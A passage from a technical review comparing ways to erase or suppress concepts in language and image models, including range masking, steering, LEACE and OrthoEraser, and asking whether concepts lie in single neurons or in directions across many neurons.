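Llama's mean-replacement results for Emotions are similar, in that using ranges reduces damage to ordinary text much more than damage to the competing concepts. I think this makes ranges look more useful for keeping an edit from acting on unrelated text than for telling "sports" from "business". That is still useful because steering at every token damages unrelated text.

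### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a vector, we can remove whatever the hidden vector contains along the direction $r$. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x.$$

Haider and colleagues took this method from Arditi and colleagues' 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The edit raised Llama's perplexity by more than 900 and reduced accuracy by 100 points on the target and by 92 to 100 points on the auxiliary classes.

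A likely cause is that all texts have a large component along this direction. Suppose the average component is 12 for sports and 10 for the other classes. Steering with $a = -2$ subtracts 4 from both, leaving 8 and 6. Removing the direction sets both to 0. This moves the other classes by 10, although they differed from sports by only 2. If this is what happened, setting the component to 10 on every text would erase the difference with far less disruption.

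The comparison is also limited because Haider and colleagues tested the direction methods in only one layer of one model, with one dataset and one value of $a$ for all four classes. The steering results for "world" changed completely when the vector came from different tokens, so other layers and strengths could change the ranking again. They also tested range masking with only one setting, so better settings might improve either range masking or the direction methods.

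### Moving a neuron's whole distribution

Activation transport tries to replace the target's activations with values typical of some other kind of text, instead of with zero. Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues developed this approach in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2025). Xavier Suau, who led the work on AURA, is a co-author.

The simplest case has one neuron and two Gaussian distributions, with means $\mu_t$ and $\mu_o$ and standard deviations $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_o$. The map that turns the target's distribution into the other is

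$$T(h) = \mu_o + \frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_t}(h - \mu_t).$$

In the earlier example, with sports articles averaging 2.0 and business articles 3.5, the map adds 1.5 to every activation, so a typical sports article ends up with a typical business value. When the spreads are equal on every neuron, as in this example, transport is the same as steering with $a = -1$. When they differ, transport also stretches or squeezes the distribution, which steering can't do.

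The map is correct only for target texts. If the edit applied it to every text, a typical business article would move from 3.5 to 5.0. Applying it only inside the sports range would leave most business articles unchanged but still move the 31% that fall inside the range. Like range masking, it would also cause a jump at the edge of the range, where 3.2 would become 4.7 but 3.3 would stay the same.

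Neither Haider and colleagues nor Fereidouni and colleagues tested transport, so we have no direct comparison between transport and range edits. A fair test would use the same layer and texts for both methods, and apply the transport map with and without a range.

### A comparison in image generators

*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE-based edit with a neuron-based one in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. Both edits were meant to stop the model from producing nudity without making other images worse.

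Their method finds the SAE features that respond most to sexual prompts and removes them temporarily to see which harmless features change. It then adjusts the edit so that it has no component along the directions of the harmless features that changed most. If $d$ is the vector to remove and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the protected directions, the edited hidden vector is

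$$\tilde h = h - \lambda\,(I - QQ^\top)\,d,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. For example, if $d = (1, 1)$ and the protected direction is $(1, 0)$, the edit subtracts only a multiple of $(0, 1)$. The harmless feature is safe, but the part of the unwanted concept that overlaps with it remains. Like APP, the method protects only what someone has identified beforehand.

On a standard set of risky prompts, a nudity detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images. It found 17 in images made with SNCE, a method that suppresses a few neurons, and 5 in those made with OrthoEraser. OrthoEraser's images also matched their prompts almost as well as the original model's, scoring 31.33 compared with 31.34 for the original and 30.87 for SNCE.

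The reported gain in image quality is harder to trust. OrthoEraser scores 1.15 and SNCE 16.64 on a measure of how far the images differ from a reference set, where lower is better. Shi and colleagues used the original model's own images as the reference. The size of the older methods' scores suggests that they come from comparisons with real photographs. If so, the two numbers aren't comparable.

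The choice of layer mattered as much as the method. Applying OrthoEraser one layer earlier increased the detections from 5 to 17, the same number as SNCE. This is another reason to be cautious about Haider and colleagues' steering results, which come from a single layer. OrthoEraser's tests don't include range masking, and concepts may overlap differently in an image generator than in a language model.

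### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on which labelled texts are available and whether someone has already trained an SAE for the model. SAEs are available for Gemma, but training one for another model takes additional computing power, and the amount depends on the SAE's size. Shi and colleagues used one with only 3,072 features and ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. Training can also produce features that never become active or that duplicate others, and the result depends on the random starting weights.

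If a suitable SAE exists and there are labelled texts for the concepts to protect, applying APP or AURA to the SAE's features is the best-supported choice, though perplexity needs checking first, given the results on DeepSeek. Without an SAE, steering inside ranges looks promising, but only one small experiment supports it. Range masking is most useful when only the target concept has labelled texts.

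The table below brings together results from different models and datasets, so small differences between its rows don't mean much.

| Method | Labelled texts needed | Training | Selectivity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range masking on neurons | Target only, if ranked by magnitude | None | No better than full masking on Gemma; usually better on GPT-2 and Llama | 1.3 on Gemma; about 1 on Llama and DeepSeek |
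| APP on neurons | Target and concepts to protect | None | Higher than range masking on average, but removes less of the target | 0.3 on Gemma; 0.1 on DeepSeek |
| Range masking on SAE features | Target only | An SAE | Higher than on neurons, except for parts of speech on Gemma | 0.5 on Gemma; 8 on DeepSeek |
| APP or AURA on SAE features | Target and concepts to protect | An SAE | Highest in the Gemma and DeepSeek tests | 0.2 to 0.4 on Gemma; about 4 on DeepSeek |
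| Steering | Target and other texts | None | Very high for some classes, poor for others | 0.9 to 5.7 on Llama |
| Steering inside ranges | Target and other texts | None | Similar to steering on average | 0.9 to 1.8 on Llama |
| Removing a direction | Target and other texts | None | Almost none in the one test | About 1,000 on Llama |
| Activation transport | Target texts and texts to imitate | A simple map for each neuron | No comparison with ranges | No comparison with ranges |

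## Whether concepts lie in ranges or in directions across many neurons

Steering with a single vector suppressed some AG News classes in Llama and left the others almost intact, so the ranges on individual neurons may only reflect a direction across many neurons. This is the strongest rival explanation for the range results, and the published experiments don't rule it out.

### How one direction puts a range on every neuron

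Suppose that sports articles differ from other articles by a fixed vector $v$, and that everything else about an article adds Gaussian noise. The activation of neuron $j$ is then

$$h_j = b_j + z\,v_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $b_j$ is the neuron's usual value, $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise, and $z$ is 1 for sports and 0 for anything else. On every neuron where $v_j$ isn't zero, sports articles form a bell curve with a shifted mean. Haider and colleagues describe what they found in almost the same terms, as Gaussian-like distributions "with distinct means". The shape of the curves therefore fits both explanations.

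Suppose the noise is independent on each of the 3,072 neurons in a Llama-3.2-3B layer, and an article being about sports shifts each neuron's mean activation up or down by a tenth of a standard deviation. On any one neuron, the activation distributions for sports articles and other articles share about 96% of their area, and the best cut-off sorts only 52% of articles correctly. When we combine the neurons along the direction $v$, the shifts add up faster than the noise, so the two groups are $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them misclassifies only about 3 articles in 1,000.

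The distance of 5.5 standard deviations is optimistic because it assumes that the noise is independent across neurons. If the noise tended to push neurons in the same directions as sports does, with a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair, the distance would fall to about 1.

Shifts this small also can't explain a successful range edit, which would require a longer direction. At $\tau = 2.5$, the sports range would contain 98.8% of sports activations and 98.7% of the others, so the edit would affect sports and other articles almost equally.

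The direction doesn't have to favour any neuron, though. The components of a randomly oriented direction in a space this large follow a bell curve, so some neurons shift two or three times as much as is typical. If the typical shift is one standard deviation, about 5% of neurons would separate the two groups by at least two standard deviations. Those neurons would look specialised for sports, although their large shifts would be due to chance.

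### A prediction for the published overlaps

We can check this against the overlaps that Haider and colleagues report for pairs of concepts. If the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, their typical size alone determines how many comparisons fall in each band of overlap. We set that size to match the share of comparisons with overlap below 25%, then use it to predict the other shares. Each of the last three columns in the table gives the measured share followed by the predicted share.

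| Model | Dataset | Below 25% (fitted) | 25–50% | 50–75% | Above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 66.7% | 13.5% / 13.4% | 10.4% / 10.4% | 9.4% / 9.5% |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 22.9% | 27.0% / 25.2% | 25.7% / 25.8% | 24.4% / 26.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4.4% | 19.7% / 19.4% | 34.1% / 33.9% | 41.7% / 42.3% |

Of the nine combinations of model and dataset, GPT-2 on AG News has the worst fit, but none of its predictions is off by more than two percentage points. The fit also doesn't depend on which of the two likely formulas Haider and colleagues used to convert AUROC into overlap, because for Gaussians of equal width the formulas differ only by a constant factor in the size of the shifts.

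We'd expect this pattern from directions that have no special relation to neurons. If concepts had their own neurons, many neurons would barely shift and a few would shift a lot, so fewer would fall in the two middle bands.

However, the four bands are coarse. A neuron that separates two concepts by 2 standard deviations falls in the same band as one that separates them by 20, so a small group of highly specialized neurons could go unnoticed. The calculation also assumes that all the curves have equal width. The calculation makes the direction account more plausible, but an experiment on the activations themselves would be more convincing.

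### Rotating the coordinates

One such experiment repeats the range edit on arbitrary mixtures of neurons:

1. Subtract each neuron's average activation and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply the vector by a random rotation matrix, so that each new coordinate mixes all the neurons.
3. Compute the target's range on each new coordinate, and set values inside it to the coordinate's overall average, which is now zero.
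4. Reverse the rotation and the scaling, and pass the vector on to the rest of the model.
5. Repeat with several rotations, and compare the results with the same edit without a rotation.

If step 3 changes nothing, the other steps cancel out and the model behaves as usual. If range edits are just as selective on rotated coordinates, a neuron's range is no more meaningful than a range on a random mixture of neurons. If they become less selective, part of the concept lines up with individual neurons. In an extreme case, a concept might shift one neuron by 5.5 standard deviations and leave the other 3,071 unchanged. After a rotation, it would shift a typical coordinate by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and ranges would no longer separate the concept.

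The first step keeps differences in scale between neurons from biasing the comparison. Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 100 and all the others have a standard deviation of 1. A rotation would spread that neuron's noise over every coordinate and roughly double the typical standard deviation. Ranges would then perform worse after the rotation even if the concept had nothing to do with individual neurons.

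Haider and colleagues don't report a rotation test. With no independent replication of range masking either, the question seems to be open.

Related work gives some support to each side. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. This favours only neurons that have their own nonlinearity, which the coordinates of a layer's output lack. By contrast, Dey and colleagues found that principal components in the image classifier AlexNet were much easier to interpret than neurons and strongly affected the network's behaviour.

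In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) zeroed sets of feed-forward neurons in Qwen3.8-27B, each about 4% of the model's total. With the set for "tipping point" zeroed, the model no longer recognised that pattern in a passage about a collapsing ecosystem but still named ecology as the subject. Zeroing the ecology set did the reverse, while zeroing random sets of the same size changed neither answer. Few neurons belonged to only one concept, and Nordfors concludes that concepts are distinguished by sets of neurons rather than by single neurons. If so, editing whole neurons can change one concept selectively without using activation ranges, provided the right set can be found.

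This evidence is preliminary. Nordfors doesn't disclose the method for choosing the neurons, and the published demonstrations cover only a few texts. In the ecosystem example, the edited model also described the passage as nonsense, so the edit damaged more than one concept.

### Comparing ranges with a fitted linear eraser

A second test would compare range masking with an edit fitted to the direction itself. Haider and colleagues did try removing a direction, which ruined Llama's predictions, probably because it also removed a component that all texts share. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, avoid this problem by removing only a text's deviation from the overall average. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. For a single target concept, their formula reduces to

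$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+}\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the target's mean minus the mean of the other texts, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $\Sigma^{+}$ is the (pseudo-)inverse of the covariance matrix. The fraction measures how far a text lies towards the target, with less weight on noisy neurons. The edit then subtracts that many multiples of $\delta$.

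Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. Their method, LEACE, makes these means equal with the smallest average squared change possible for a linear edit.

The edit is also fairly selective. With four equally common classes, the average sports article moves three quarters of the way to the mean of the other classes, while the average article from the other classes moves only a quarter of the way towards sports. With 14 classes, the fractions are 13/14 and 1/14.

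If the concept is a direction, LEACE changes activations much less than range masking does. In the example with 3,072 neurons and two equally common groups, LEACE moves a typical article by about 3 standard deviations and makes the two group means equal. Setting 30% of the neurons to their averages would move the article by about 30 standard deviations, but the group means would still differ by 4.6 standard deviations in the other neurons. A fair comparison would therefore use the same layer, tokens and texts for both methods, and measure the harm to other concepts and to perplexity at the same loss on the target concept. Haider and colleagues don't report a comparison with LEACE.

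SPLINCE, a later linear method, may be an even better comparison for range masking. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it gives the same guarantee as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the hidden vector and a second label. Here, the second label could be the auxiliary classes that the edit should leave unchanged.

LEACE could also reveal ranges that aren't by-products of a direction. After the edit, all classes have the same mean on every neuron, so their distributions on a neuron can differ only in spread or shape. If ranges recomputed after the edit still singled out sports, they'd contain information that no linear classifier can use. Suppose concept A puts a neuron at −1 or 1 equally often, and concept B always puts it at 0. The means are equal, so LEACE doesn't change the neuron, but a narrow interval around 0 picks out B every time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect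 Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar two-dimensional case, where a non-linear boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

AUROC would be a poor measure for this check. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that equal means don't force AUROC to 0.5. If one class is always at 0 and the other is at −1 90% of the time and at 9 the other 10%, both average 0, but the first is higher 90% of the time.

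The controls could follow those in *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings. The researchers used a simplified form of LEACE to erase known features of the signal, such as the strength of a frequency band. They repeated each erasure with a random set of directions, with shuffled feature values and with random numbers in place of the feature. They then trained a new probe on the edited vectors to see what was left.

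A probe could read the feature in 847 of 945 combinations of model, task and feature, but erasing it met the standard for a causal effect in only 648. So in about one in five combinations, the information was present without clear evidence that the model relied on it. The same could be true of a neuron on which two concepts have well-separated ranges.

### When the size of an activation carries information

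Some networks store some information by magnitude rather than direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat the tokens they had read. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at its own order of magnitude instead of in its own direction. These are called "onion" representations because they have layers of different sizes.

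This shows that magnitude can carry information, but it doesn't support the ranges that Haider and colleagues use. For example, a neuron might store two items as $h = a + 0.1b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1. Its activation is then −0.9 or 1.1 when $b = 1$, and −1.1 or 0.9 when $b = -1$. Any interval that contains both values for $b = 1$ also contains 0.9, which is a value for $b = -1$, so a range of a few standard deviations around the mean can't isolate $b = 1$.

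*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives a different reason to think that magnitude matters. A network built from piecewise-linear units divides its activation space into regions, called polytopes, and applies a different linear function in each. A vector that grows without changing direction can therefore cross into a new region, where the network applies a different function to it. But the boundaries of these regions usually depend on many neurons, whereas the edges of an activation range depend on only one.

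A range can also describe a model's behaviour correctly even when nothing in the model detects it. After GPT-2's last layer, the model only rescales the hidden vector and computes a weighted sum of its values for each label. Suppose three labels get scores of $-h$, 1 and $h$, where $h$ is one neuron's value and the 1 comes from other neurons. The middle label wins exactly when $h$ is between −1 and 1. Editing the neuron's values within that interval would suppress the label well, although the scores are only weighted sums.

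So a range can be useful for editing a concept even if it isn't a natural unit. Someone who wants Llama to stop writing "she" benefits from an edit that does less harm to other pronouns and ordinary text, whatever the reason for the difference.

Whether the ranges come from a direction matters more for interpretation. If they do, finding a "sports" range on neuron 481 doesn't show that the neuron has any particular role in handling sports. It would be more useful to study the direction, or the larger set of neurons that contribute to it.

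### Whether the concept is gone or only hidden

Even a successful edit may only stop the concept from affecting the model's answer. A new probe could still detect the information, and later layers or retraining could restore it.

A newly trained linear probe would very probably still detect the concept after range masking. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear probe fails only if all class means are equal. Range masking moves the target concept's mean close to zero and is designed to leave the other means unchanged, so the means stay unequal unless the others were already near zero.

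In the earlier example with sports at 2.0 and business at 3.5, zeroing the sports range increases the gap between the two averages from 1.5 to about 2.6. The accuracy of the best cut-off on that neuron falls from 93% to 84%, because the edit also zeroes 31% of business activations. But a sports article would have zeros on nearly all neurons of this kind, and a business article on fewer than a third. With ten such neurons and independent noise, a probe could count the zeros and sort more than 99% of articles correctly. The zeros identify the target concept more reliably when the edit affects other concepts less. The edit can still change the model's answers, because the output layer isn't retrained to use the zeros.

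Later layers can also restore a concept. If an edit changes only the last token of an article at a middle layer, attention in the next layers can copy information about sports from the other tokens. Belrose and colleagues address this with "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. Haider and colleagues edited one layer at a time, so we don't know whether editing ranges at several layers would remove more of the concept or only do more damage.

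The best recent evidence on retraining comes from methods that change a model's weights. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and World War II, one at a time from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then retrained each edited model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. When they had used earlier erasure methods, retraining brought Llama's accuracy on four-option questions about the concept back to 70–76%, compared with 25% for guessing.

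Suslik and colleagues suspected that part of the knowledge survives in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, so they split the embeddings into features and subtracted the ones related to the concept. Combined with edits to the feed-forward layers, this limited accuracy after retraining to 35%. Erasing a concept from only part of the model can leave enough behind for retraining to restore the rest quickly.

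They also included the kind of control that the range experiments lack. Editing embeddings without retraining lowered Llama's accuracy on the target concept to 46%. Accuracy was 70% when they replaced the same tokens' embeddings with an average, and 77% when they added noise. The effect therefore depended on the content of the edit as well as on which tokens it changed.

The question format also affects how much remaining knowledge a test detects. RMU is an earlier erasure method that pushes the model's internal vectors for a concept towards random ones. After erasure with RMU, Gemma correctly answered 7% of open-ended questions about the concept, but 43% when it could choose from four options. A test that only requires a model to name a class could miss this leftover knowledge.

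Range masking should be easier to undo than any of these methods because it changes no weights. Anyone who can switch off the mask can restore the concept immediately. If the mask stays on, retraining could still move the concept to unedited neurons or shift its activations just outside the old ranges. Repeating the retraining procedure that Suslik and colleagues used, with the original ranges kept fixed, would test this.
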